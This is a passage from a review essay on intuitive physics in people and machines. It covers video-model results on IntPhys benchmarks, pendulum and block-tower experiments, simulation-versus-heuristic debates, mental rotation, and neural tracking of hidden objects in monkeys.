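*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) then introduced a harder test. Its 1,416 videos show photorealistic scenes with moving shadows, and objects go out of sight behind obstacles or because the camera turns away. The videos test permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (objects keep their shape and structure). They come in groups of four in which the same movement is possible in one setting and impossible in another, so a system can't succeed by learning that some movements look odd. For example, a ball can roll straight along an empty path, but not if a brick lies in the way.

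| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |

The main-set scores overstate the models' ability, since Bordes and colleagues report the best of many runs with different settings. The human scores come from the majority vote of three viewers, who judged each video by itself, a harder task than comparing two. V-JEPA 2, which Meta also uses to plan robot actions, trained on far more video than V-JEPA but scored only slightly higher. The Cosmos result also complicates Garrido and colleagues' account of why V-JEPA succeeded. Cosmos compresses video to generate it, and Bordes and colleagues class it with the pixel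 predictors, yet it scored 85 per cent on the older test. Predicting in a representation that wasn't learned for generating video may help, but a model can pass without doing so.

Limited memory explains part of the fall in performance. V-JEPA processes clips of a few seconds, and objects in IntPhys 2 stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests. If a model loses track of an object, its errors reveal little about its grasp of physics. But psychologists consider memory part of object permanence, so limited memory doesn't fully excuse the failure. Camera movement isn't the main problem, because the models were also close to chance with a fixed camera.

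All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the low scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o are weak evidence of what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do. Results from 2026 mostly concern smaller video predictors. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a *world model*, a learned predictor of how an environment changes, whose surprise rises when objects jump to random places in three simple simulated environments. A jump in plain view is the easiest violation to detect, and PLATO's spliced videos deliberately excluded it. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), a small classifier that read a video model's inner layers could tell possible IntPhys scenes from impossible ones about 70 per cent of the time, which is well above chance but far from reliable, even in these simple scenes.

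### Whether object concepts must be built in

Garrido and colleagues conclude from V-JEPA's success that intuitive physics doesn't require hardwired core knowledge. They are right about permanence, continuity and constancy of shape in simple scenes. V-JEPA has a built-in design, but nothing in it singles out objects. It still learned these expectations from video, which refutes the claim that they can't be learned this way.

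Core knowledge is a hypothesis about how humans come to have their expectations, and evolution or a baby may have taken a different route from the one that works for a network. V-JEPA also failed on solidity, one of the principles that infants have according to the hypothesis, while both ADEPT and PLATO did better than chance on it. This fits the idea that built-in objects help most when objects have to interact. However, PLATO and V-JEPA trained on very different videos, and PLATO's came from the same simulator as its main test, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

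A more direct test is to train V-JEPA on what infants see. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, used 472 hours of video from cameras on the heads of three young children. The network scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2, though three other networks, including V-JEPA 2, scored only 52 to 54 per cent in the same comparison. Su and colleagues suspect that children also learn from their own movements, which the video doesn't record. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, trained a similar network on recordings from an 868-hour collection. It also stayed near chance on PLATO's tests and scored only in the mid-50s on IntPhys.

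The infant-view networks may have failed because they had too little training, so these failures don't show that infants' visual experience is too poor to teach physics. According to Xu and Cai's figures, the network that Su and colleagues trained processed about 470,000 clips, while the large V-JEPA processed about 276 million and had about seven times as many parameters in its encoder.

### Surprise in the wrong place

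A high score on such tests does not show what produced it. In the permanence test, V-JEPA's average surprise was about 0.56 for the possible videos and about 0.008 (1.4 per cent) higher for the impossible ones. A difference this small is consistent enough to separate two matched videos, but it could come from anywhere in the picture.

Xu and Cai therefore marked where and when each violation becomes visible and compared the surprise there with the surprise over the whole scene. They tested an early version of their infant-trained network on 150 pairs of PLATO's test videos. Judged by surprise over the whole scene, the usual measure, it got 66 pairs right. In 19 of these, its surprise at the violation was not higher for the impossible video, so the correct answer came from elsewhere in the scene. In another 24 pairs, it was right at the violation but wrong over the whole scene. This network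 was weak to begin with. The large V-JEPA did better, and its accuracy on continuity rose from about 68 per cent over the whole scene to 73 at the violation. But the accuracy of the network that Su and colleagues trained fell from about 80 to 54 per cent, which is close to chance.

A network might also pass a permanence test without keeping track of the hidden object. V-JEPA did well when it saw only two frames and had to predict the next fourteen. Garrido and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to keep a visible ball in a long prediction than to remember one that has already disappeared. If the ball is visible in those two frames, the network can pass by predicting that scenes with a ball will still have a ball two seconds later. That regularity is real, but predicting it does not require representing the ball behind the screen. ADEPT's particles do represent the ball there, so one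 can check where ADEPT places it at every moment.

None of these tests requires acting on the scene, either. An observer who had learned only which events usually follow which, the lowest level of Pearl's hierarchy, could pass them all. Stahl and Feigenson's infants did act, dropping the toy that had seemed to hover. V-JEPA can't, because it predicts what will happen next but has no way of representing an action.

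## Wrong predictions about simple motion

When adults draw how they expect an object to move, they often get even very simple motion wrong. McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980), in *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, asked students to draw the path of a ball that rolls out of a curved tube. Once the ball leaves the tube, nothing pushes it sideways, so it continues in a straight line in the direction it was moving at the exit. Many students instead drew a path that kept curving.

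The usual explanation is that people believe a moving object carries an inner force, called *impetus*, that keeps it going until the force runs down. On this theory, a ball that goes round a bend acquires a force that keeps it curving after it exits. Perceptual noise explains many errors about block towers, but not this one. Someone who misjudged the ball's direction at the exit would draw a straight line at a slightly wrong angle. A curved drawing must come either from a mental physics engine with a wrong law of motion or from something other than the engine.

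Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave the problem to college students and to children aged 4 to 12. Preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, while schoolchildren were more likely to draw a curve. Children therefore seem to pick up the error in their early school years, rather than being born with it and slowly growing out of it. This pattern fits a belief about motion better than an engine that improves with experience.

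### The cut pendulum

The drawings would be evidence against the physics engine if people drew what they simulate. Smith, Battaglia and Vul tested this in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains* by giving 32 students three versions of a problem in which a ball swings on a cord until the cord is cut. In the *catching* task, students moved a bucket to where they thought the ball would land. In the *releasing* task, the bucket was fixed and students chose when to cut the cord. Both tasks hid the ball's flight and showed students only whether it had landed in the bucket. In the *drawing* task, which always came last, students drew the ball's path on paper for four positions of the pendulum.

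The right answer depends on how the ball is moving when the cord breaks. At the top of the swing it is still for an instant, so it drops straight down. At the lowest point it is moving sideways at full speed, so it falls in a curve. With the experiment's 35-degree swing and the nearest bucket, a ball released at the lowest point would land a little over half a cord's length to the side, and a student who thought it would drop straight down would miss by that much.

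The researchers' model of a student places the ball by Newton's equations for free fall,

x(t) = x₀ + v_x t,  y(t) = y₀ + v_y t − ½ g t²,

where x₀ and y₀ are the ball's position at the cut, v_x and v_y are its speeds sideways and upwards, and g is the strength of gravity. The model adds uncertainty about how far away the pendulum is, an error that grows with the length of the fall, and imprecise timing of the cut. Its predictions correlated with the students' average results at 0.988 for catching and 0.998 for releasing. The true answers did nearly as well (0.969 and 0.989), so the students' mistakes are better evidence. They tended to put the bucket too close to the centre of the screen, for instance, and the model's deviations from the truth matched theirs at 0.92 for catching and 0.93 for releasing.

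Only 7 of the 32 students drew roughly correct paths, and only 2 got all four right. The most common mistake was to draw the ball leaving in a straight line at an angle. Smith and colleagues extended the drawn paths down to the height of the buckets and found that the errors in the drawings tended to run opposite to the model's (a correlation of −0.41). Students' drawings were also only weakly related to their own catches, with a correlation of 0.17. By comparison, four of a student's attempts to catch the ball predicted the fifth with an average correlation of 0.52.

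These results also count against the impetus explanation. It predicts that people will expect a ball released from a pendulum to follow its old arc for a while and then drop. Nobody drew this path, and only 11 per cent of people drew it in the 1981 study that introduced the task. An impetus model described five students' catching and releasing better than any other model, but none of those five drew an impetus path. The students' drawings varied so much that a single shared theory of motion, right or wrong, is unlikely to have produced them.

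A pendulum drawn on paper does not move, which might explain the bad drawings. Smith and colleagues therefore had 67 other students draw on a screen with a mouse, about half of them after watching the pendulum swing. Watching changed the drawings but did not make them more accurate. For the top of the swing, 24 per cent of those who saw only a still picture correctly drew a straight drop, compared with 6 per cent of those who had watched. Many of those who had watched thought the ball was still moving at that point. For the lowest point, those who had watched were less likely to draw a straight drop, but no more likely to draw the correct curve.

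Smith and colleagues conclude that people have at least two ways of reasoning about motion. They use something like the physics engine when they need a precise answer, because a bucket in slightly the wrong place misses the ball. For a drawing, a rough rule such as "it's moving right and gravity pulls it down" seems good enough. The researchers think it is less likely that people have one engine and misreport its output when they draw, because people make the same errors when they describe the motion in words without having drawn anything. They also suggest a good test, asking for more precise drawings. If people choose their method by the precision they need, the drawings should get better.

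Good catching doesn't show that people simulate, either. Davis and Marcus point out that a physics engine and a formula would place the bucket in the same spot, so accuracy can't show which one people use. The model that fitted so well is itself a formula that solves for the landing point without calculating the positions in between. Its success is evidence that people have an accurate causal model of falling, whether or not they run it step by step.

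Another task that Davis and Marcus describe gives better evidence for simulation. People must say which of two equally tall glasses, one narrow and one wide, has to be tilted further before it pours when both are filled to the same level. The answer is the narrow one. For a simple box-shaped glass of height H and width w, filled to height h, the water reaches the rim at an angle θ that satisfies tan θ = 2(H − h)/w, as long as water still covers the bottom. Schwartz found in 1999 that 19 of 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses got it wrong, while people who imagined tilting them did much better. Imagining the movement therefore seems to have let them use knowledge that they couldn't use by thinking about the question in words.

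### Lost blocks, reversed events and an impossible probability

Critics of the simulation account also looked for errors in the kinds of scenes its supporters use. In *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2019) ran one experiment on each of three claims that they say any simulation account must make. These are that objects do not disappear from the simulation, that time advances together for everything in it, and that probabilities estimated by counting its results obey the rules of probability.

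One experiment tested whether objects persist in people's predictions. In each question, 100 people saw an unstable tower of ten blocks and four pictures of collapsed towers, and chose the picture that showed how the tower would end up. One picture came from a physics engine, and the other three had the wrong blocks. The original tower stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember it. On average, people got 6.3 of 14 questions right, where guessing would give 3.5.

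| What was different in the wrong pictures | Correct answers (guessing gives 25%) |
|---|---|
| One block had a different shape | 19% |
| The tower's two colours had changed places | 30% |
| There was one extra block | 33% |
| One block had a different colour | 40% |
| One block was missing | 59% |
| Two blocks were missing | 68% |
| Three blocks were missing | 69% |

A simulator might ignore colour, but it needs a block's shape to work out how the block falls. It also can't leave a block out of a tower without changing how the others move. However, people may track the blocks while they simulate and still be unable to list them afterwards. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues object that a person who can tell whether the tower falls should also be able to tell what happens to a particular block. That doesn't quite follow, since someone might answer a question about one block by attending to it from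 the start. Half of the online participants also failed to meet the inclusion criteria, so some who remained may not have been trying very hard.

In the test of timing, 60 people watched the first two seconds of scenes that lasted about ten seconds and predicted whether a red or a blue object would hit the ground first. Each object was part of a separate chain of events, such as balls rolling down ramps or lines of falling dominoes. People got 4.8 of 12 right on average, fewer than the six expected from guessing. The researchers had chosen scenes in which the eventual loser looked ahead when the clip stopped, so the score doesn't show how well people do in general. But scoring below chance is still informative, because a very noisy simulator would get about six right, whereas a rule such as "the object that's moving faster will win" would repeatedly choose the loser.

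The researchers illustrate why timing matters with a bottle rolling towards a closing door. To predict whether the bottle gets through, a person has to simulate it and the door at the same time. The two chains in the experiment never touched, though, so a person could have simulated each one separately and then compared how long they took. Someone who did this might well get the order wrong. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a simulator that updates the whole scene at once than against simulation in general.

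The third experiment tested judgements of probability. In each clip, a cannonball flew towards a falling pink sphere, and the clip stopped well before they could meet. Sixty people rated how likely the sphere was to end up on the grass. At another point, they rated how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass. If someone runs ten simulations and the sphere lands on the grass in six, four of them after a hit, the ratings should be 60 and 40 per cent, and the second can never exceed the first. A person who ran a few new simulations for each question might give the second a higher rating by chance, but not on average.

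Yet people rated the version with the hit 7.3 percentage points higher on average. Psychologists call this the *conjunction fallacy*, and until then they had studied it mostly in judgments about people. Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, report that people made the same error in later experiments with towers as well as balls, with still pictures as well as videos, and with several wordings of the question. In the 2019 experiment, people who said they had simulated or visualised the scenes made larger errors than the others, which is hard to explain if heuristics cause the errors.

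### Too weak and too strong

Davis and colleagues argue more broadly that simulation is both too weak and too strong to be a general theory of how people reason about the physical world. It is too weak because people draw conclusions from far too little information to run a simulation. Anyone can tell that an eel in a closed fish tank will stay in the tank. Reaching this conclusion by simulation would require knowing how eels swim, or inventing many ways they might swim and checking that the eel never gets out. Similarly, if an airline loses a locked suitcase and it turns up three days later in the wrong city, battered but still locked, the owner knows that a shirt packed in it is still inside. The owner doesn't know what happened to the suitcase in between, so they have no known sequence of events to simulate.

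A crude simulator with solid walls would also keep the eel inside, however it swam, but a person who sees that the swimming doesn't affect the result has no need to simulate it. There is evidence that people do notice such constraints. In a 2013 experiment by Smith, Dechter and others, people watched a ball bounce around a table and kept guessing which of two targets it would reach first. A noisy simulation fitted most of their guesses. But when the table's layout meant that every possible path led to the same target first, people knew the answer much earlier than the simulation predicted.

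On the other hand, simulation is too strong an account of human reasoning, because a correct physics engine would get things right that people get wrong. A balance beam tips towards the side with the greater total of weight multiplied by distance from the pivot, and untrained people make systematic mistakes about this. A balance beam is a kind of block tower, so the program that Battaglia and colleagues used to model people's judgments of towers contains the physics needed to predict the beam. Marcus and Davis (2013) found that adding noise to the program's perception did not produce the human mistakes. The same physics also covers gyroscopes, whose behaviour people can't predict and find hard to believe even while watching it.

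One defence, suggested by the pendulum results, is that people use the engine only when a task calls for a precise prediction about something in front of them. This may explain errors about balance beams on paper, but it doesn't explain well why gyroscopes baffle people, since real ones baffle them just as much. Defenders would have to add that the engine leaves out some of Newtonian mechanics, which is plausible, since game engines also simplify physics. But they would then need to specify which parts are missing, and if they based the list on people's known errors, their explanation of those errors would be circular.

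Davis and colleagues similarly object that researchers who favor physics engines tend to study scenes that suit them, such as towers of neat blocks and discs that attract each other at a distance. They say almost nobody has tested real stacks of dishes, overfull grocery bags or branches that may or may not hold a child, and that the correlations might look less impressive if someone had. They add that the theory makes no general, testable predictions until someone can state in advance which problems people solve with a noisy Newtonian engine.

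Davis and colleagues are only slightly more sympathetic to the idea that people learn what happens from experience, as a neural network might. Someone who has caught many things would simply have learned where to put the bucket. They find this plausible for familiar skills, and for things like scrambled eggs, whose physics nobody could be simulating in their head. They doubt that it explains how people combine separate pieces of knowledge, as when they predict what will happen to a full cup of coffee on top of a tower that is about to fall. A physics engine that covers both blocks and liquids would handle this case, but a system that had learned about each separately might not.

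### Simulating only what matters

*Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning* (Bass, Smith and colleagues, 2022) attributes the conjunction fallacy to partial simulation, in which people save effort by leaving out whatever seems irrelevant. This can make two events together seem more likely than one of them alone. Suppose the pink sphere is falling straight towards the hole. Asked whether it will end up on the grass, a person simulates the sphere alone, sees it drop into the hole in nine runs out of ten, and answers 10 per cent. If the question also mentions the cannonball, the person includes it in the simulation, sees it knock the sphere onto the grass in half of the runs, and answers 50 per cent.

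Partial simulation makes other testable predictions. The fallacy should shrink if the shorter question draws attention to the cannonball without asking about a hit. It should also be weak in scenes with little to leave out, but Davis and colleagues, who are among the critics, report that it appeared in some tasks with only one moving object. A supporter of partial simulation could say that people had left out something that wasn't moving, such as a wall. That reply would be fair if the model had predicted the omission before anyone saw the ratings.

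Partial simulation doesn't explain the missing blocks as easily. People in that experiment had to choose between heaps that differed in their blocks, so every block was relevant, and the blocks in a collapsing tower all push on each other. The explanation would also have to assume that people can't follow ten blocks at once, whether or not they matter. People do have trouble imagining several moving objects, but this is a limit on what they can simulate, not a choice about what is worth simulating.

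### Switching to a rule

Another reply is that people simulate when it takes little mental effort and use a heuristic when it takes more. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics*, tried to find the point at which people switch. They showed 42 students cups of marbles and asked how far each cup would have to tilt before a marble fell out. The 54 cups differed in shape, fullness, and the size and shape of their marbles. On average, students guessed about 8 degrees too high when the true angle was small and about 10 degrees too low when it was large.

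A noisy physics engine predicted the guesses that were too high but not those that were too low. A simple weighted sum of the four features did better for the large angles. The researchers had fitted this sum to the true angles instead of to people's answers, which counts in its favour. They combined the two as follows:

judgment = average of the noisy simulations, if T ≤ B
judgment = w₁ × marble size + w₂ × fill height + w₃ × marble shape + w₄ × cup shape + b, if T > B

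Here T is how long the simulation takes, and B is the boundary at which people are assumed to give up on it. The weights w₁ to w₄ and the constant b come from the fit to the true angles. Because the simulated cup tilts at a constant speed, T is the angle at which it pours. The best value for B was 68 degrees. The combined model correlated with people's answers at 0.834, compared with 0.772 for simulation alone and 0.733 for the weighted sum alone. Its typical error was 10 degrees, compared with 17 for simulation and 12 for the weighted sum.

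This model seems to be what the critics asked for, because it specifies when people use each method. But Li and colleagues chose the boundary using all of the data and, as they acknowledge, did not test the model on new cups. There is also a simpler explanation. Students answered with a slider that ran from 0 to 135 degrees, so its middle was 67.5. People who are unsure tend to drift towards the middle of a scale, which would make their guesses too high for small angles and too low for large ones, with the change close to where the researchers found it. A slider that ran to 180 degrees would show which explanation is right, because the change should stay near 68 degrees if it reflects the effort of simulation.

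The model also doesn't explain how people know that a simulation will take too long before they have run it. They might start to simulate and give up, or they might judge how long it would take from how the cup looks. Li and colleagues leave this open and suggest tracking people's eye movements. Response times could also help, because people who start simulating and give up should be slow on the cups that pour late, while people who go straight to the rule should be quick.

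Researchers who think people use both simulation and rules disagree about which is faster. Li and colleagues compare simulation to slow, deliberate thinking and the heuristic to quick intuition. Smith and colleagues suggest the reverse, with automatic simulation for catching a ball and deliberate, verbal rules for explaining its path. Both might be right about their own tasks, since people can be quick with rules they have used often and slow with ones they have to work out. But the disagreement means that "people use simulation and rules" isn't yet one theory, and evidence for one version may count against another.

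### How many abilities

If people reason about motion in several ways, someone who does well on one question should tend to do well on others that call for the same way of reasoning. In *How many factors underly cognitive mechanics?*, Hartshorne, Gutierrez and Li looked for groups of questions that the same people tended to get right, using 121 multiple-choice questions from five standard tests of basic mechanics. The 463 people they analysed got an average of only 29 per cent of these questions right, but 81 per cent of a few easy extra ones. The statistical analysis suggested four underlying factors.

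The tests had 12 questions about an object tossed into the air and 7 about a ball leaving circular motion. Someone who believes in impetus should get both kinds wrong, thinking that a tossed ball carries an upward force that runs down and that a circling ball carries a force that keeps it turning. But the tossing questions depended mainly on two of the four factors, and the circular-motion questions hardly depended on those two. This fits the scattered pendulum drawings better than it fits a single theory of impetus. The evidence is indirect, though, because the analysis scored answers only as right or wrong and so couldn't show whether people had chosen the impetus answer.

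The four factors do not necessarily correspond to four mechanisms in the mind. Hartshorne and colleagues note that parts of a single system can also appear as separate factors, and they found few obvious patterns in what the questions in each group had in common. Their study was exploratory because no existing theory predicts how many factors there should be or which questions belong to each. It also used only written questions, whereas people in Mitko and colleagues' tasks judged scenes they saw, and a single score accounted for most of the results. Both findings could hold if people have one general ability to predict what they see and a more fragmented set of beliefs for answering questions in words. Hartshorne and colleagues plan to test people on both kinds of task in one study. If this explanation is right, the visual tasks should form their own group.

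## Imagining an object in motion

Schwartz's tilted glasses suggest that people can sometimes solve a problem by imagining a movement when thinking in words fails. The best-known measurements of imagined movement come from studies of *mental rotation*, turning an object in the mind to see it from another side. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of solid shapes built from cubes and asked whether both drawings showed the same shape. The time people took to recognise a match rose linearly with the angle between the two views, by roughly one second for every 60 degrees. People were no quicker when they could have aligned the pair by turning one drawing on the page than when the shape had to turn in depth, so they seemed to be turning the solid shape, not the flat drawing.

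A process can take longer for larger angles without going through the positions in between. In 1976, Lynn Cooper tested whether imagined rotation goes through them by having people imagine a shape turning and showing them a test shape partway through. When the test shape appeared at the angle the imagined shape should have reached, people judged it equally quickly however far the imagined shape had turned. Otherwise, they took longer the further the test shape was from that angle. This is hard to explain unless the steps of the imagined rotation correspond to positions a real shape would pass through as it turned.

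Timing can also show which of two methods a person uses on the same problem. Davis and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by Schwartz and Black with two gears of different sizes, one with a knob on its rim and the other with a matching groove. People had to say whether the knob would meet the groove when the gears turned. One method is to imagine both gears turning, which should take longer when they have further to turn. Another is to compare distances along the rims. Interlocked rims move past the contact point at the same speed, so the knob meets the groove only if

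r₁ × θ₁ = r₂ × θ₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are the gears' radii and θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles that the knob and the groove must travel to reach the contact point. This comparison should take about the same time for any angle. The results largely fitted these predictions. Realistic drawings encouraged people to imagine the turning, and schematic ones encouraged them to compare distances.

### The objection from knowledge

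The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn objected that such times may reflect what people know about movement rather than an image-like process. People know that a real object takes longer to turn further, so they may take longer to imagine a larger turn, even if their minds contain only sentence-like descriptions of the object. His objection is part of a long dispute about whether mental images are, in the words of *Illusions of Imagery and Magical Experiences*, "pictorial or propositional". The objection is weaker against Shepard and Metzler, who asked people only whether the shapes matched, than against experiments that tell people to imagine a movement.

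The tilted glasses are harder for Pylyshyn's side to explain, because if people imagined the tilt by acting out their stated beliefs, they should have reached the same wrong answer. But they could still have been relying on unspoken knowledge of how water behaves. In a related experiment, people who tilted real glasses stopped at the same angles as people who only imagined tilting them. When the real glasses had weighted bottoms, people stopped too early, apparently because the growing pull on the hand made the water seem to move faster. Imagining a tilt therefore seems to draw on a sense of forces as well as on sight. This supports the idea that people have an internal model of tilting, but it doesn't show what form the model takes.

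Mental rotation is also hard for some machines. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) tested models that take pictures as input and answer in text, and used mental rotation because it is hard to break down into steps in words. The models tended to fail at the operations that took people longest. The result is weak evidence about the strongest current models, since those tested date from 2025 or earlier, but it suggests that a system can describe a picture well without being able to transform it step by step.

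### Catching a ball that bounces out of sight

If people can run a movement forward in their heads, they should be able to predict where a moving object will be after it disappears. Smith and Vul (2013), in *Sources of uncertainty in intuitive physics*, tested this with a version of the computer game Pong. A ball crossed the screen for two-thirds of a second, a grey rectangle hid the rest of its path, and 52 students moved a paddle to where they thought it would arrive. They caught 44 per cent of the balls, compared with the 11 per cent expected from guessing. They caught 69 per cent when the hidden path was shortest and had no bounces, and 32 per cent when it was longest and had two.

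The students' misses were not random. They put the paddle too close to the middle of the screen, and the more uncertain the path, the stronger this tendency became. On the shortest straight paths, they shifted it by 24 per cent of the distance from the ball's true end point to the middle, and on the longest paths with two bounces by 84 per cent. Smith and Vul's model explains this by combining a noisy simulation with a prior expectation that the ball will end up near the middle:

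estimate = (c/σ_c² + m/σ_m²) / (1/σ_c² + 1/σ_m²)

Here c is the middle of the screen, m is the average end point of the simulations, σ_m is the spread of the simulated end points, and σ_c is the spread of end points the person expects around the middle. If the two spreads are equal, the estimate lies halfway between c and m. Longer paths and extra bounces increase σ_m, which moves the estimate towards c.

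Smith and Vul compared this model with one that took the true end point of each path and added the error typical of that distance and number of bounces. For the longest paths with two bounces, the simulation's predictions correlated with the students' average paddle positions at 0.82, compared with 0.45 for the other model. Noise in the ball's imagined movement and bounces mattered much more than errors in seeing where it started. Davis and colleagues object that the only justification for including an expectation that the ball will end near the middle is that it fits the data. People may drift towards the middle when unsure, as they might have done with the slider in the marble experiment. Students could also have learned the expectation from the game, in which the ball never arrived in the top or bottom fifth of the screen, but their bias did not grow over 648 attempts.

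Like the bucket in the pendulum experiment, the paddle shows only where people think the ball will end up, not whether they imagined it at each point along the way.

### One object at a time

Balaban and Ullman (2025), in *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination*, ran nine experiments with 313 people. Participants watched animated balls bounce and then vanish, imagined the rest of the movement, and judged when each ball would hit the ground. Their estimates were close to the truth with one ball but changed considerably with two balls that bounced independently.

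Balaban and Ullman compared two models. In the *parallel* model, people imagine both balls moving at once. In the *serial* model, they imagine only one ball moving at a time. Suppose one ball would land 1 second after vanishing and the other after 1.5 seconds. The parallel model predicts responses at about 1 and 1.5 seconds. The serial model predicts responses at about 1 and 2.5 seconds, because people start imagining the second ball's fall only after finishing the first. Errors in seeing or timing would scatter responses around the correct times, whereas serial imagining would delay the second response by a predictable amount. The serial model fitted people's responses better.

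The other experiments tested different explanations:

- People might have trouble making two responses. An experiment designed to rule this out still found that they imagined the balls serially.
- They might treat two balls as one object if the balls moved together. Very strong grouping cues of this kind helped, but not enough to remove the limit.
- The vanishing or the complicated bouncing might have been the problem. The limit also appeared when the balls went out of sight more naturally, and when the physics was extremely simple.
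- People might have been saving effort. According to Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination*, offering them "a bunch of money" made no difference.

People did much better with two balls that stayed visible until they landed, so the difficulty lies in imagining the movement. *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits* reports that people can typically follow three or four visible objects, but only one or two if they must also remember which is which. Balaban and Ullman had expected people to be able to imagine three or four moving objects too. Ullman says he can close his eyes and see a tower of blocks fall without feeling any limit, so introspection is a poor guide to how many objects people can imagine moving.

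The one-object limit also makes it more likely that people in Ludwin-Peery and colleagues' timing experiment simulated the two chains of events one after the other, which would help explain why they so often got the order wrong.

### A hidden ball in the monkey brain

Recordings from monkeys provide the most direct evidence that a brain tracks an object it can't see. In *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* (Rajalingham, Sohn and Jazayeri, 2025), two monkeys played a game much like Smith and Vul's, using a joystick to move a paddle. The ball moved at a constant speed, sometimes bounced once, and spent the last 0.6 to 1.9 seconds of its path behind a screen.

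A player can win without tracking the ball while it is hidden. The ball's speed and direction before it disappears determine where it will arrive, so the brain could work out the end point at once and wait. The brain could also simulate the ball's motion, which would put the paddle in the same place. To do that, it would have to represent a position that changes from moment to moment, rather than just the fixed end point.

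Rajalingham and colleagues looked for this changing position in the activity of 1,889 neurons in the dorsomedial frontal cortex, an area near the top front of the brain that contributes to timing. A weighted sum of the activity gave the ball's position, and the same weights worked whether the ball was visible or hidden. The decoded position correlated with the true one at 0.97 horizontally and 0.83 vertically. The vertical figure is more informative because the ball always moved to the right, so neurons that only tracked time would also predict much of its horizontal position. The monkeys' eyes tended to follow the hidden ball too, but the correlations stayed above 0.6 after accounting for eye and hand movements. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with the monkeys' gaze held still.

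The team had already trained 192 small neural networks on the game before recording from the monkeys. Some networks learned only to intercept the ball, others also learned to report its position while it was visible, and the rest had to report its position both while it was visible and while it was hidden. The networks that learned only to intercept missed by 1.7 degrees of visual angle on average, compared with 2.0 to 2.3 degrees for those that also reported the hidden ball. The monkeys missed by about one degree. The game can therefore be played without simulation, and learning to track the hidden ball did not make the networks better at intercepting it.

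However, the networks that tracked the hidden ball had activity more like the monkeys'. Across all the networks, how accurately the ball's hidden position could be read from a network explained about half of the variation in its similarity to the monkeys' brain activity, while skill at the game explained about a fifth. Many different networks can play the game about equally well, so behaviour alone would not show which of them works most like a brain.

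About a quarter of a second after the ball started moving, the researchers could already decode from the recordings where it would end up, and errors in this early signal predicted the monkeys' later mistakes. None of the networks reproduced this signal. The monkeys may make a quick guess and then refine it by following the ball. Rajalingham and colleagues are cautious about this interpretation, since the signal may mostly reflect the ball's starting position and speed, and they did not alter the neurons' activity to see whether the monkeys used it. They also suggest that the quick guess might be a simulation that runs much faster than the ball moves.

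The tracking signal followed a ball in real time as it moved behind the screen. But imagining that a vase will fall while it still stands on the shelf requires a simulation that runs ahead of events. Nobody has yet decoded the intermediate steps of such a simulation, and the early signal in the monkeys showed only the end point.

### Coarse bodies and fine detail

Most objects have complicated shapes, which makes them harder to imagine moving than a dot. Video games keep two versions of such an object, a detailed surface to draw on the screen and a rough *body*, such as a box or cylinder, to work out collisions. Balaban and Ullman (2025), in *Physics versus graphics as an organizing dichotomy in cognition*, propose that the mind makes a similar split. Someone who imagines catching a water bottle could move a plain cylinder and add the label or the ridges only if a question required them.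 The split would also explain how people with aphantasia, who report having no mental pictures, could predict motion, since they would still be able to simulate the physics.

In a 2023 study by Yichen Li and others, 178 people watched one polygon move towards another, which then vanished, and pressed a key when they thought the two had met. They responded on average 31 milliseconds earlier when the moving polygon was heading for a dent in the other's outline than when it was heading for a bulge, although the true collision times were the same. This would be expected if people's rough bodies fill in dents, bringing the imagined surface closer than the real one. Random error would not make responses consistently earlier for dents. In another experiment, 50 people were less likely to notice a small triangle added inside a dent than one of equal size added to a bulge.

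Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning*, looked for similar bodies in networks that learn to mark which pixels belong to an object. They trained 16 networks on polygons and used each network's marked shapes to predict collisions. They supplied the true speed and slid the moving shape forward until it overlapped the other one, so the predictions depended only on the network's outlines. The predictions matched people's judgments best partway through training, since the outlines were too coarse before that point and too exact after it. Larger networks tended to reach the best match sooner. A smaller study by the same team, *Towards aligned body representations in vision models* (2026), found that small networks fill in dents more than large ones do.

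Gizdov and colleagues suggest that limited resources may lead both brains and networks to use coarse bodies. The evidence for this is weak so far. A network whose outlines go from too coarse to too exact must at some point be about as coarse as people are, whatever causes the coarseness in people. The researchers also report that simple geometric smoothing of the true shapes reproduces the human effect equally well.

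Whether a machine should represent objects as coarse bodies depends on its task. ADEPT's rough shapes helped it handle unfamiliar objects, and a robot that must predict when a person will step aside may need to model how that person simplifies the scene. But a robot that picks up a mug by its handle needs a representation that includes the hole in the handle.

### Shortcuts for ten blocks

Coarse bodies do little to make block towers easier to simulate, because the blocks are already simple boxes. The difficulty is the number of blocks. The tower program moves all ten at once and repeats the simulation three to seven times to match people's answers. People who could move only one imagined block at a time would have to imagine 30 to 70 movements. At the speed Shepard and Metzler measured for mental rotation, toppling one block through 90 degrees takes a second and a half, so the whole judgment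 would take 45 to 105 seconds. People may well imagine falls faster than they rotate an unfamiliar shape, but they can judge smaller towers better than chance in under two seconds.

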